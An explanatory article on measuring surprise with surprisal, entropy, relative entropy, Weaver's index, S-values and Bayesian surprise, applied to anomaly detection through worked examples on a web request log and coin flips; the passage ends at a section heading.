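# Measuring Surprise with Likelihood and Relative Entropy, and Its Use in Anomaly Detection

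## How is surprise measured in bits?

Anomaly detection is the search for the few events in a stream of data that do not fit its usual pattern, such as a fraudulent payment, a server that has begun to fail, or a photograph unlike anything in an image classifier's training data. Most streams are too long for anyone to read, so people need a way to choose which events to examine. A common approach is to build a probability model of normal data and rank events by how improbable they are under it. Information theory, the mathematical study of communication, measures this improbability in bits. Surprisal is the measure for a single event, and entropy is the average surprisal of events drawn from the model. Cross-entropy and relative entropy apply when the data may come from a source other than the model.

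We can compute all of them by hand in a small example. A web service logs its requests, which come in four types. When the service is healthy, half of the requests are of type A, a quarter are of type B, and an eighth are of each of types C and D. The type of one request doesn't help predict the type of the next. This gives the distribution P = (1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/8). These probabilities come from the field's founding paper, *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Shannon, 1948), which uses them for a source that emits the letters A, B, C and D.

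### Surprisal

The surprisal of an outcome x under a model P is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave it:

s(x) = −log₂ P(x)

An outcome that was certain has a surprisal of 0, an outcome with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and each further halving of the probability adds another bit. In the request log, an A has a surprisal of 1 bit, a B has 2, and a C or a D has 3. A one-in-a-million event has a surprisal of about 20 bits.

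Surprisal uses a logarithm so that the surprises of independent events add. The probabilities of independent events multiply, so an A followed by a C has probability 1/2 × 1/8 = 1/16. Its surprisal is 4 bits, the sum of 1 bit for the A and 3 bits for the C. *A Review of the Application of Information Theory to Clinical Diagnostic Testing* starts from this requirement and concludes that only a function of the form −log p meets it. To see why, let f(p) be the surprise of an event with probability p, and suppose that f falls as p rises and that f(pq) = f(p) + f(q). Choose the unit so that f(1/2) = 1. Then f(1/4) = 2, f(1/8) = 3, and in general f(2⁻ᵏ) = k. For a fractional exponent, let p = 2^(−m/n). Then pⁿ = 2⁻ᵐ, so n × f(p) = m and f(p) = m/n. Thus f(p) equals −log₂ p at points that are arbitrarily close together, and because f always falls as p rises, it must also equal −log₂ p between them.

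Shannon also gave more practical reasons for using a logarithm. Adding one relay to a machine doubles the number of states it can be in but adds just 1 to the base-2 logarithm of that number, and people feel that two punched cards should hold twice as much information as one. In the same paper, he credited J. W. Tukey with the word "bit", short for "binary digit". Natural logarithms give a unit called the nat, equal to about 1.44 bits.

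The word "surprisal" came later. *The Bit Scale*, a paper on scoring tests, credits it to Myron Tribus, whose book on thermodynamics appeared in 1961, although Edward Samson had already used it in a 1951 Air Force report. Chemists use the word for a different quantity. IUPAC's *surprisal* entry defines it as −ln(P/P₀), where P is a distribution of reaction products and P₀ is a prior distribution of the same products. This definition compares two probabilities, so it is closer to the likelihood ratio below. *Measuring surprisal in sound sequences* notes that researchers also apply the word loosely to violated expectations in general.

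Surprisal is always relative to a model. *Novelty or Surprise?* notes that the probability depends on some context or model even when the definition mentions no context. Suppose the service runs a backup at 3 a.m. that sends only C requests. Each request carries 3 bits under P but almost none under a model that includes the time of day. Surprisal also describes the event alone, unlike Bayesian surprise, which measures how much an observation changes an observer's beliefs.

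### Entropy

The entropy of a distribution is the average surprisal of outcomes drawn from it:

H(P) = −Σ P(x) log₂ P(x)

For the healthy service, the entropy is 1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 + 1/8 × 3 + 1/8 × 3 = 1.75 bits per request. Outcomes with probability 0 add nothing to the sum, a convention that lecture notes from MIT justify by continuity. With four types, the largest possible entropy is 2 bits, when all four are equally common.

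Shannon proved that no code can use fewer binary digits per letter, on average, than the entropy. He also gave a code that reaches this limit for these four letters: 0 for A, 10 for B, 110 for C and 111 for D. The length of each codeword equals the surprisal of its letter, so common letters get short codewords and rare ones get long codewords. No separator is necessary because no codeword begins another. A log of a million requests then takes about 1.75 million binary digits, where a fixed two-digit code would take 2 million. The codewords also give a strategy for guessing the next request with yes-or-no questions ("Is it A?", then "Is it B?", then "Is it C?"), which takes 1.75 questions on average.

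### Comparing the data with the model

A monitoring system compares incoming data with a model of how things used to be. Let Q be the distribution that the requests now come from, while the system still computes surprisals under P. The average surprisal it records is the cross-entropy of Q and P:

H(Q, P) = −Σ Q(x) log₂ P(x)

The relative entropy, or Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, is

D(Q||P) = Σ Q(x) log₂ [Q(x)/P(x)]

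One line of algebra connects them. For any single outcome, log₂ 1/P(x) = log₂ 1/Q(x) + log₂ Q(x)/P(x). Averaging both sides over data from Q gives

H(Q, P) = H(Q) + D(Q||P)

The average surprisal under the model equals the entropy of the data, H(Q), plus the relative entropy, D(Q||P). H(Q) is the average number of bits each log entry would need with a code built for the current data, and D(Q||P) is the average number of extra bits needed if the old code is kept. *Relative Entropy and Mutual Information*, in Elements of Information Theory, similarly describes relative entropy as the inefficiency of assuming one distribution when another is true.

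The likelihood ratio Q(x)/P(x) is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by its probability under another. Its logarithm, which is the quantity averaged in relative entropy, equals the surprisal under P minus the surprisal under Q. The logarithm is positive when the data favour Q and negative when they favour P, and the logarithms for independent requests add up. Relative entropy is therefore the average evidence for Q per observation when Q is true. The Grand Locus (2019), a statistics blog, introduces relative entropy as the discriminating information that an observer can expect from future messages, and points out that this amount depends on which source is really sending them.

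That was also the original setting. *On information and sufficiency* (Kullback and Leibler, 1951) presented the measure as a generalisation of Shannon's definition of information, and Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Kullback-Leibler-type distance measures* traces it to the statistical problem of discriminating between populations. The same entry lists other names, including "directed divergence" and "information for discrimination". Shannon's paper uses "relative entropy" differently, to mean the ratio of a source's entropy to the largest value it could have with the same symbols. For the four letters, that ratio is 7/8.

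Relative entropy is never negative, and it is 0 only when the two distributions are identical. TU Berlin's *Relative Entropy (Kullback-Leibler Divergence)* calls this inequality the most fundamental result in information theory. It follows from ln t ≤ t − 1, which holds for every positive t, with equality only at t = 1. If we set t = P(x)/Q(x) and average over Q, the left side becomes −D(Q||P) in nats. The right side becomes the total probability that P gives to the outcomes possible under Q, minus 1, which cannot exceed 0. A model that doesn't match the data therefore gives a higher average surprisal than a correct model of the same data. A change in the data, however, need not raise average surprisal.

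These sums all assume outcomes that can be listed. A response time can take any value in a range, so each exact value has probability 0, and the model instead supplies a density, which is probability per unit of volume (here, per unit of time). Unlike a probability, a density can exceed 1, which makes minus its logarithm negative. If response times spread evenly over a quarter of a second, the density is 4 per second and the result is −2 bits. The same density is 0.004 per millisecond, which gives about 8 bits, so the score depends on the choice of coordinates. Shannon derived the continuous case in the final installment of *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (October 1948) by dividing the range into many small regions and letting them shrink. An interval of width w has a probability of roughly the density times w, so its surprisal grows without limit as w goes to 0. In a likelihood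 ratio the two widths cancel, so relative entropy carries over to continuous data without this problem.

### Two faults in the request log

Suppose first that a fault makes all four request types equally common, so that Q = (1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4). C and D requests, which have a surprisal of 3 bits each under P, now make up half the traffic. Average surprisal under P rises from 1.75 to (1 + 2 + 3 + 3)/4 = 2.25 bits. The entropy of the new data is 2 bits, and the remaining 0.25 bits is D(Q||P).

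In the second fault, the service receives only A requests, perhaps because everything that handles the other three types has crashed. Then Q = (1, 0, 0, 0), and every request has a surprisal of 1 bit, the lowest that P assigns. The entropy of Q is 0, but D(Q||P) is log₂ [1/(1/2)] = 1 bit, four times its value in the first fault.

| State of the service | Entropy of the data (bits) | Relative entropy (bits) | Average surprisal under P (bits) |
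|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 1.75 | 0 | 1.75 |
| All types equally common | 2 | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| Only A | 0 | 1 | 1 |

An operator who watches for a rise in average surprisal would catch the first fault but mistake the second, which is a larger departure from healthy behavior, for unusually predictable traffic. Average surprisal differs from its healthy value by H(Q) − H(P) + D(Q||P). The relative entropy D(Q||P) is never negative, but the entropy difference H(Q) − H(P) can have either sign. In the first fault, both are +0.25 bits, so average surprisal rises by 0.5 bits. In the second, entropy falls by 1.75 bits and relative entropy is 1 bit, so average surprisal falls by 0.75 bits. The two parts can also cancel. If a quarter of requests were A and three quarters were B, average surprisal would be 1.75 bits, the same as on a healthy day, even though relative entropy would be about 0.94 bits.

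The second fault also shows that the order of the arguments matters. D(P||Q) measures how badly an "only A" model describes data from the healthy service. That model gives B a probability of 0, but a quarter of healthy requests are Bs, so the sum contains 1/4 × log₂ [(1/4)/0] and is infinite. Liese and Vajda's definition makes the divergence infinite whenever the second distribution rules out something that the first allows. The first fault does not show the asymmetry, because both directions happen to give 0.25 bits there. Elements of Information Theory explains that relative entropy is not a true distance, because the two directions generally differ and it does not satisfy the triangle inequality.

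The value is infinite because a single B proves that the service is not in the "only A" state. A run of As can't prove that the service is unhealthy, however long it is, because a healthy service can produce the same run by chance. Each A doubles the likelihood ratio in favour of the fault, so ten in a row bring it to 1,024 to 1.

### False alarms and AUROC

A detector raises an alarm when a score reaches a chosen threshold. Its false-positive rate is the share of normal cases it flags. With a threshold of 3 bits of surprisal, the detector flags every C and D, so its false-positive rate is 25%. It flags half of the requests during the first fault and none during the second. When anomalies are rare, even a much lower false-positive rate can produce more false alarms than an operator can handle. At a rate of 1%, a million normal requests yield 10,000 false alarms.

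Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more anomalies. To compare scores without choosing a threshold, researchers plot the share of anomalies caught against the false-positive rate at every threshold and report the area under that curve, called the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic). The AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly scores higher than a randomly chosen normal case, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is equivalent to random guessing, and 1 means the scores separate anomalies from normal cases perfectly.

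Suppose every request during a fault counts as an anomaly and its surprisal is the score. For the first fault, a faulty request scores higher than a healthy one with probability 1/2 and ties with it with probability 5/16, so the AUROC is about 0.66. For the second, every faulty request is an A, which ties with the half of healthy requests that are also As and scores below the rest, so the AUROC is 0.25. An AUROC below 0.5 means the score tends to rank faulty requests below healthy ones. Reversing the score, so that low surprisal indicates an anomaly, would raise the AUROC to 0.75 for the second fault but lower it to about 0.34 for the first.

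## Is an improbable event always a surprising one?

Suppose someone flips a fair coin twenty times and records the results in order. Every sequence has a probability of 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million, and so a surprisal of 20 bits. Twenty heads would surprise most people, but an irregular mixture of heads and tails would not. Surprisal can't explain the difference, because it is the same for both sequences.

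Jean d'Alembert questioned whether a very long run of heads could ever occur, and Antoine-Augustin Cournot held that events of very small probability do not happen, a principle that Émile Borel later turned into a law (Hand, 2015). Taken literally, the principle rules out every sequence of 1,000 fair coin flips, because each has a probability of 1/2¹⁰⁰⁰, yet anyone who flips a coin 1,000 times gets one of them. The principle is usable only for events that someone has singled out for a reason, and statisticians and philosophers have disagreed about what that reason should be.

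### Weaver's surprise index

In 1948 the mathematician Warren Weaver proposed comparing the probability of what happened with the probabilities of what could have happened instead. Weaver's example, which Bunescu and Uduehi (2022), in *Distribution-Based Measures of Surprise for Creative Language*, quote, was a hand of bridge. There are more than 635 billion possible hands of thirteen cards, all equally likely, and every deal produces one of them, so a hand is not surprising merely because it was improbable. Weaver's surprise index divides the expected probability by the probability of the outcome x:

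λ(x) = Σ P(y)² / P(x)

The numerator is the average probability the model assigns to the outcome that occurs. For the healthy service it is 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + 1/64, or about 0.34, so the index is 0.69 for an A, 1.38 for a B and 2.75 for a C or a D. *A surprising result about surprise index* (Cook, 2024) gives the example of counting a random person's legs, where the index is close to 1 for two legs and large for any other number.

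Weaver could not work out the sum for the Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent events, but R. M. Redheffer did so in 1951. For a large mean m, the sum is about 1/(2√(πm)). If the service normally logs 100 errors an hour, a count of 100 has an index of about 0.7 and a count of 130 has an index of about 49.

When all outcomes are equally likely, the index is 1 for each of them. This removes the puzzle, since no sequence of fair coin flips counts as surprising. But it also means that all heads gets the same score as any other sequence, and a bridge hand of thirteen spades gets the same score as any other hand.

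The statistician I. J. Good considered the numerator of Weaver's index somewhat arbitrary, and in 1956 he allowed other kinds of average in its place. With a geometric mean, the base-2 logarithm of the index is surprisal minus entropy, which is −0.75 bits for an A, 0.25 for a B, 1.25 for a C or a D, and 0 for every coin sequence.

Both versions depend on how the observer divides up the outcomes. If the observer records only the number of heads, Weaver's index for twenty heads rises from 1 to about 131,000, while the index for ten heads is 0.71. But the observer could equally well pick an irregular sequence in advance and count the flips that match it, and a perfect match would then also have an index of about 131,000. The indices, like average surprisal, also fail when the service receives only A requests. Weaver's index multiplies across independent events, so twenty As in a row have an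 index of about 0.0006, the lowest possible for twenty requests.

Bunescu and Uduehi tested whether such indices detect creative language better than surprisal alone. They hid one word in each of 4,000 passages and had BERT, a language model, assign probabilities to the words that could fill the gap. In a tenth of the passages, the hidden word was a substitution that had made a news headline funny. They scored each measure by the area under its precision-recall curve, on which random guessing gets about 10%. Surprisal scored 46.2% and Good's index 39.4%. For novel metaphors, surprisal scored 38.2% and Good's index 33.8%. A classifier that combined surprisal with entropy and two other features of the distribution scored higher, with 49.5% on the headlines and 42.3% on the metaphors, so the probabilities of the alternative words added some information. Bunescu and Uduehi suspect that the indices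 scored lower because BERT's probabilities were poorly calibrated.

### Tail probabilities and S-values

Statisticians usually reduce the data to a single number, the test statistic, and calculate the p-value, which is the probability that the model would produce a value at least as extreme. Rafi and Greenland (2020), in *Semantic and cognitive tools to aid statistical science*, recommend converting the p-value to an S-value, −log₂ p, which is the surprisal of getting any result at least as extreme as the one observed.

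If the statistic is the number of heads in twenty fair coin tosses, only one sequence has twenty heads, so its p-value is 1/2²⁰ and its S-value is 20 bits. The probability of fifteen or more heads is about 0.021, so a sequence with fifteen heads has an S-value of 5.6 bits. The probability of ten or more is 0.59, so a sequence with ten heads has an S-value of 0.77 bits. An irregular sequence with ten heads therefore has a surprisal of 20 bits but an S-value below 1 bit.

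An S-value of s bits is as surprising as s heads in a row from a fair coin. The usual threshold for statistical significance, p = 0.05, is weak by this standard, because it amounts to 4.32 bits, or little more than four heads. Particle physicists require nearly 22 bits before they announce a discovery. Rafi and Greenland apply the scale to a study of antidepressant prescriptions in pregnancy, which reported no association with autism after one analysis gave a p-value just above 0.05. The S-value was 4.31 bits against "no association" but only 1.42 bits against a doubled rate, so the data were more compatible with a doubling than with no association. *Interpreting statistical evidence with S values* (Huber, 2025) has since applied the method to trials of a treatment for blood flow.

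The result depends on the choice of statistic. An alternating sequence (heads, tails, heads, tails and so on) has only ten heads, but it changes from one side to the other at all nineteen opportunities, which happens with a probability of 1/2¹⁹. Counting changes instead of heads reverses the verdict on the two patterned sequences:

| Twenty flips | Surprisal (bits) | Weaver's index | S-value, counting heads | S-value, counting changes |
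|---|---|---|---|---|
| All heads | 20 | 1 | 20 | 0 |
| Alternating | 20 | 1 | 0.77 | 19 |
| Irregular, with ten heads and ten changes | 20 | 1 | 0.77 | 1 |

An analyst who chooses the statistic after seeing the data can make any sequence look remarkable, for example by counting the flips that match the sequence just observed. Mayo (2025) warns that such data dredging and cherry-picking often lead researchers to infer effects that do not exist. One remedy is to multiply the p-value by the number of statistics the analyst could have used, which subtracts the logarithm of that number from the S-value. A search through 1,000 statistics subtracts about 10 bits, and a search through all 2²⁰ possible target sequences subtracts 20 bits, which leaves an S-value of zero.

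Good later proposed using the probability of the outcome itself as the statistic, which seems to avoid the choice. The p-value is then the total probability of all outcomes no likelier than the one observed. For a fair coin this is 1 for every sequence, so every S-value is 0. But if the coin lands heads 50.1% of the time, all tails is the least probable sequence, with an S-value of 20 bits, and all heads is the most probable, with an S-value of 0. To prevent such jumps, *Significance testing with no alternative hypothesis* (Howard, 2009) proposed a modified p-value, also called the s-value but distinct from the S-value above. It runs from 0 to 1 and is large only when other outcomes were much more probable than the one that occurred. For all tails from this coin it is 0.04. For a fair coin it is 0 for every sequence, as is Good's logarithmic index.

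### A rival explanation

Twenty heads in a row make people wonder about the coin. The philosopher Paul Horwich based a definition of surprise on this reaction in 1982. He defined an event as surprising only if it greatly reduces the probability of the circumstances that made it seem improbable. This happens when some initially implausible alternative would have made the event highly probable. Baras (2019) quotes and criticises this definition in *Why Do Certain States of Affairs Call Out for Explanation?*

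Suppose that, before the first flip, the odds that the coin has two heads are one to a million. A two-headed coin is certain to give twenty heads in twenty flips, and a fair coin does so with a probability of 1/2²⁰, so the likelihood ratio is 2²⁰, or 1,048,576. By Bayes' theorem, multiplying this ratio by the prior odds gives odds of about 1.05 to 1, or a probability of 0.51 that the coin has two heads. After only ten heads, the probability would have been 0.001, and a single tail would have reduced it to 0. Some models of learning use a related ratio, the Bayes factor surprise.

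The same reasoning applies to a hand of thirteen spades. Science News' *Thirteen Spades* describes a practical joker who stacks the deck once in a million deals. If every stacked deck gives the victim thirteen spades, such a hand is about 635,000 times as likely to come from the joker as from chance.

Schlesinger and later Harker (2012), in *A Surprise for Horwich*, objected that an event can still be surprising after every rival hypothesis has been ruled out. If careful tests had shown a die to be fair and it then landed on five ten times in a row, we would be more surprised than ever. Baras replies that they are describing a feeling, whereas Horwich's followers want to know when an event calls for an explanation. Lottery winners are astonished but have no reason to doubt that the draw was fair. Conversely, after a thousand heads in a row, nobody is surprised by another, although the run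 still needs explaining. Tom Stoppard's play *Rosencrantz and Guildenstern Are Dead* opens with a run of 92 heads, and *Why Throwing 92 Heads in a Row Is Not Surprising* defends Guildenstern's remark that the run should not cause surprise. On Horwich's definition, that is correct only for an observer who is already almost certain that the coins are fair. Even if the prior odds of a rigged coin were one in a million, 92 heads would make rigging overwhelmingly probable.

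Baras raises a different objection, about which rival explanations to allow. A die that lands 3535353535 seems to need an explanation, but a weighted die would not produce that pattern. A magician who controls the die and likes orderly sequences would explain it, but a magician who likes 1642346124 would explain that sequence equally well, so allowing such rivals would make every result count as surprising. Baras rejects the option of allowing only rivals that come readily to mind, because a demon with a prior probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ might come to mind too. He finds that requiring rivals to have a non-negligible prior probability gives the right verdicts, but that Bayes' theorem then gives them without any need for the notion of a "striking" event.

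That is a serious problem for philosophers who treat strikingness as an independent reason for belief, as some do when they argue that the laws of nature look fine-tuned for life. It matters less to someone who just wants to measure surprise, because the theorem also deals with the magician. In the coin example, suppose the odds that a magician is at work are one in a million, split evenly among magicians who each favour a different one of the 2²⁰ possible sequences. Whichever sequence occurs, the likelihood ratio for the matching magician is 2²⁰, which exactly cancels that magician's 1/2²⁰ share of the prior. The odds that some magician is at work therefore remain one in a million. Twenty heads raise suspicion only because explanations that favour all heads start with far more than an equal share of the prior. This answer requires someone to supply the prior probabilities, and two observers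 who supply different ones will disagree about what is surprising.

### Short descriptions

"Twenty heads" is a complete description of one sequence, while an irregular one has to be spelled out flip by flip. Algorithmic information theory turns this contrast into a measure. The Kolmogorov complexity of a sequence is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that makes a standard computer print it. Maguire, Moser and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing Patterns in Randomness*, define surprise as the difference between surprisal and this length, a quantity known as randomness deficiency:

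d(x) = −log₂ P(x) − C(x|P)

Here C(x|P) is the length of the shortest program that prints x when the computer can look up the probabilities in P. If an 8-bit program could print twenty heads, their deficiency would be 12 bits. Most sequences have no program much shorter than 20 bits, so their deficiency is about 0. In the simplicity theory of cognitive scientist Jean-Louis Dessalles, an event is similarly unexpected when it is simpler to describe than to produce. One of his examples is a driver who sees the odometer read 66,666 km.

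The measure also detects a long run of A requests. Each A carries only 1 bit of surprisal, but even a very long run has a short description, so its deficiency grows by almost 1 bit with each request. A typical healthy log has no description much shorter than its surprisal, so its deficiency stays small.

Kolmogorov complexity is hard to use in practice because no algorithm can compute it in general. Its value also depends on the programming language. The difference between any two languages has a fixed upper limit, but that limit can easily exceed the 20 bits at issue here. Maguire and colleagues illustrate their idea with thirty coin flips that all come up 0, which they describe as "Print thirty zeros". They compare the phrase's length of 18 characters with the sequence's length of 30 bits, although the units differ. At even 2 bits per character, the phrase would take 36 bits, which is longer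 than the sequence.

Maguire and colleagues replaced the ideal program with a simple compressor for lottery numbers. It encodes the gaps between successive numbers and gives short codes to small or repeated gaps. It needs 12 bits for 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and averaged 30.9 bits over 624 real draws of the Irish National Lottery, while a code that treats all draws alike needs 23 bits. The researchers bought two randomly generated tickets, which compressed to 31 and 30 bits, and mixed each with four sequences that compressed to between 15 and 29 bits. They asked 130 students to rank the five sequences in each set by how likely each was to be the real ticket. The students ranked the real ticket first 64% of the time in one set and 66% in the other, compared with 20% for guessing. Across the two sets, the correlation between rank and compressed length was 0.965.

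These results show that people treat a pattern as evidence against a random source, but not that they measure description length directly. The real ticket was always the least compressible of the five, so a student who thought a person or a program had made up the neat ones would have given the same answers as a student who measured description length. The researchers also avoided the word "surprise" and asked only about likelihood.

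### The rivals behind p-values and short descriptions

You can calculate a p-value without specifying a rival hypothesis, but the choice of statistic makes a test better at detecting some rivals than others. Counting heads is a good way to detect a biased coin, and counting switches between heads and tails is a good way to detect flips that depend on the previous flip. R. A. Fisher, who developed much of significance testing, disliked calculating a test's power, which is its chance of detecting a given rival. But he accepted that some tests are more sensitive than others, and Senn (2015), in *Fisher's Alternative to the Alternative*, quotes Jimmie Savage's suspicion that sensitivity is much the same thing as power.

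An S-value, −log₂ p, measures the evidence for a rival hypothesis that always produces results at least as extreme as the one observed. Suppose a coin lands heads fifteen times in twenty flips. A fair coin gives at least fifteen heads with probability p = 0.021. The rival is a process that flips a fair coin twenty times and starts again whenever it gets fewer than fifteen heads, so each sequence it can produce is 1/p times as probable as under the fair coin. The base-2 logarithm of that likelihood ratio is the S-value, 5.6 bits. This rival has an unfair advantage because the analyst sets the cut-off at the observed result. The best-fitting ordinary rival, a coin that lands heads 75% of the time, has a likelihood ratio of only 13.7, or 3.8 bits. Rafi and Greenland's figures for a standard test show a similar gap: at p = 0.05 the S-value is 4.32 bits, but the largest likelihood ratio is 6.83,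 or 2.8 bits. They also insist that an S-value measures information against a hypothesis, never for one, because a failure in any background assumption could have produced the same p-value.

Randomness deficiency is also the logarithm of a likelihood ratio. If no program is the beginning of another, the numbers 2^(−C(x|P)) add up to at most 1, so they can serve as the probabilities of a rival distribution that puts more weight on sequences with shorter programs. The logarithm of this rival's likelihood ratio against P is −C(x|P) − log₂ P(x), which is d(x). When P is true, the average likelihood ratio is at most 1, so a deficiency of k bits or more occurs with probability at most 1/2ᵏ. This bound needs no further correction for searching through many patterns, because a more elaborate pattern takes more bits to describe, which already lowers the deficiency.

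Prior odds play the same role as description length. Odds of one in a million correspond to 19.93 bits. If a code uses 19.93 bits to name the two-headed coin, 0.07 of the 20 bits remain, and 2^0.07 is 1.05, the same odds that Bayes' theorem gave. Maguire and colleagues accept that their account and the Bayesian one are equivalent "at the limit", but they consider theirs more convenient because it requires no list of hypotheses. Instead, the choice of compressor determines which patterns their method can detect. Their compressor gives shorter descriptions to draws with small and repeated gaps between lottery numbers, but it would not detect a draw that matched the organiser's telephone number.

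Likelihood ratios do not explain every feeling of surprise. The driver who sees 66,666 km is surprised but does not suspect the odometer, and Maguire and colleagues note that a cloud shaped like a dog can startle someone without changing their beliefs. A comment on the LessWrong post *Another Non-Anthropic Paradox* suggests that the feeling evolved to make people investigate when one of their assumptions has become too improbable. What people already know matters too. In *Human Perception of Surprise* (2018), Chhibber, Goh and colleagues showed 106 participants facts from Wikipedia and compared their reactions with a score computed from how much each fact's subject differed from other members of its category. The correlation was only 0.27, and participants were far less likely to find a fact surprising if they already knew it.

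## Does surprise lie in the event or in the change of belief?

A television with no signal shows static, a field of black and white dots that changes at random. Suppose a frame has 640 × 480 pixels, each equally likely to be black or white, independently of the others. For a viewer who knows this, every frame has a surprisal of 307,200 bits, however long they watch, because earlier frames don't help predict the next one. But the viewer learns nothing useful after the first moment, when they see that the set has no signal.

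The computer scientists Laurent Itti and Pierre Baldi argue that surprise lies in the change an observation makes to someone's beliefs. They use the example of television static, which carries the most information in Shannon's sense but is, in the long term, "the most boring of all television programs" (quoted in Zarcone, van Schijndel and colleagues, 2016, *Salience and Attention in Surprisal-Based Accounts of Language Processing*). Similarly, a light that blinks steadily against a still background keeps setting off a detector of local flicker but surprises a viewer only briefly.

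### Measuring a change of belief

Itti and Baldi, in *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention*, consider an observer with several hypotheses about the world. Each hypothesis h has a prior probability p(h), and Bayes' theorem turns this into a posterior probability p(h|y) once the observer has seen y. Bayesian surprise is the relative entropy between the two sets of beliefs:

D(posterior||prior) = Σ p(h|y) log₂ [p(h|y)/p(h)]

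Bayesian surprise is 0 if the observation changes no beliefs. Itti and Baldi call its unit a "wow". One wow corresponds to a doubling of a hypothesis's probability, so it is the same size as a bit. The same observation can produce different amounts of surprise in two observers, or in one observer at different times.

*A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner, 2022) reverses the arguments and uses D(prior||posterior), which it traces to a 2002 chapter by Baldi. The order can matter a great deal. For example, suppose someone picks a coin that is equally likely to be fair or two-headed and flips it once. The probability of heads is 3/4, the average of 1/2 and 1.

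| Result | Probability that the coin is two-headed, after the flip | Surprisal (bits) | D from posterior to prior (bits) | D from prior to posterior (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 2/3 | 0.415 | 0.082 | 0.085 |
| Tails | 0 | 2 | 1 | Infinite |

After heads, the two directions nearly agree. After tails, D(posterior||prior) is 1 bit, because the probability that the coin is fair has doubled from 1/2 to 1. D(prior||posterior) is infinite, because the two-headed coin has positive probability under the prior and zero under the posterior. Measured by D(prior||posterior), any observation that eliminates a hypothesis is infinitely surprising, even if the hypothesis was already very unlikely.

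Bayes' theorem also connects Bayesian surprise with surprisal. It states that p(h|y)/p(h) = p(y|h)/p(y), so we can replace the ratio inside the logarithm:

D(posterior||prior) = Σ p(h|y) log₂ [p(y|h)/p(y)]

The term −log₂ p(y) is the same for every hypothesis and comes out of the sum, which leaves

D(posterior||prior) = −log₂ p(y) − Σ p(h|y) [−log₂ p(y|h)]

The first term on the right is the surprisal of y. The second is the surprisal that y would have for someone who already knew which hypothesis was true, averaged over the posterior. For heads, this average is 2/3 × 0 + 1/3 × 1 = 0.333 bits, so the difference is 0.415 − 0.333 = 0.082 bits. For tails, only the fair coin remains, so the average is 1 bit and the difference is 2 − 1 = 1 bit. The average surprisal of the flip is 0.81 bits, of which 0.31 bits are about which coin it is and 0.5 bits are only about how it landed.

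Surprisal is therefore an upper limit on D(posterior||prior), but not on D(prior||posterior), which equals the prior average of −log₂ p(y|h) minus the surprisal. For heads, D(prior||posterior) is 0.5 − 0.415 = 0.085 bits.

The identity explains the example of static. Suppose a viewer assigns a prior probability of 1/1,024 to a lost signal and knows that no ordinary broadcast would produce such a picture. The first frame has a surprisal of 307,210 bits, 10 of which measure the change in the viewer's beliefs. Every later frame has a surprisal of 307,200 bits and leaves those beliefs unchanged. Similarly, once the coin has landed tails, each further flip has 1 bit of surprisal and no Bayesian surprise.

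*Modeling the arousal potential of epistemic emotions using Bayesian information gain* (2025) applies the same decomposition to emotions such as curiosity. It treats surprisal as an observation's capacity to arouse someone, and divides it into Bayesian surprise and a remainder called perceived uncertainty. Bayesian surprise shrinks as a person sees the same novel thing repeatedly, which explains habituation in the model.

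Itti and Baldi regard their definition as the only consistent one, and they criticise detectors that look for outliers. Suppose an observation has a probability of 1/1,000 under each of two hypotheses. Its surprisal is about 10 bits, but it does not help to choose between them, so its Bayesian surprise is 0 and, by their account, an alarm would be a false positive. *Novelty or Surprise?* accepts the arithmetic but doubts that their definition is the only or the best Bayesian one, and leaves open which measure better matches the processes that make animals surprised. A more practical problem is that an observation that is improbable under every hypothesis may mean that the true explanation is not on the list. Bayesian surprise cannot detect this, because it measures only how belief moves among the hypotheses already listed.

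### What the beliefs are about

The answer also depends on how finely the observer divides the possibilities. Zarcone and colleagues give the example of someone who turns on a television expecting CNN and finds the BBC. A viewer who knows the channels revises a belief, but one who understands no English and groups both as "channels I don't understand" has almost nothing to revise.

Dividing the hypotheses more finely can make Bayesian surprise equal to surprisal. Let the hypotheses about the coin include how it will land: two-headed (probability 1/2), fair and about to land heads (1/4), and fair and about to land tails (1/4). Heads eliminates the last possibility and multiplies the probabilities of the other two by 4/3. D(posterior||prior) is then log₂ (4/3), or 0.415 bits, which equals the surprisal. For tails, both are 2 bits. By the same reasoning, a viewer with beliefs about every pixel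 of the next frame of static would revise them by 307,200 bits with each frame.

An influential theory of reading connects surprisal to the change in belief. People slow down at unexpected words, and in 2001 Hale proposed that a word's difficulty is proportional to its surprisal. Levy (2007), in *Expectation-based syntactic comprehension*, started from the idea that difficulty comes from revising beliefs about the sentence's structure. For example, "The girl saw the boy with a telescope" has two structures, depending on who has the telescope. Levy measured the revision by the relative entropy D(posterior||prior) and proved that it equals the surprisal of the new word.

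The proof relies on the assumption that each complete structure contains all the words of its sentence. A new word w then eliminates every structure in which it does not come next. The probability of each surviving structure rises by the same factor, 1/p(w), so the average logarithm of that factor is −log p(w). In terms of the identity above, the words of a structure have probability 1 given that structure, so the remainder is 0. The result holds for any probabilistic grammar, provided that nothing outside the sentence changes the reader's beliefs at the same time. The result also means that, under this theory, reading times cannot distinguish two grammars that assign the same probabilities to words.

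Vigly's 2024 linguistics dissertation, *The Cost of Information*, questions the assumption that meaning determines the words. Suppose a reader expects either "countryside" (probability 3/4) or "language" (1/4) and then sees "langauge". If a writer who meant "language" would misspell it this way with probability 1/8, the observation has probability 1/32 and a surprisal of 5 bits. Only 2 of these bits measure the change in the reader's belief about the intended word, and the other 3 come from the spelling.

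Vigly tested this distinction with a self-paced reading experiment, in which participants control how quickly they move through a text. The target word was either expected or unexpected in context, and appeared with or without a typo. Vigly also calculated the word's surprisal under 21 language models, including versions of GPT-3 and Llama 3. The models gave high surprisals to misspelled words whether or not the intended word was expected, but people slowed relatively little for a typo in an expected word and much more for one in an unexpected word.

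Vigly concludes that reading effort depends on how much the reader's beliefs about meaning change. The results are hard to reconcile with the surprisal that language models assign to the printed letters. But another explanation is possible, because a reader who overlooks two swapped letters has in effect read the correctly spelled word, which has low surprisal.

### Eighteen definitions

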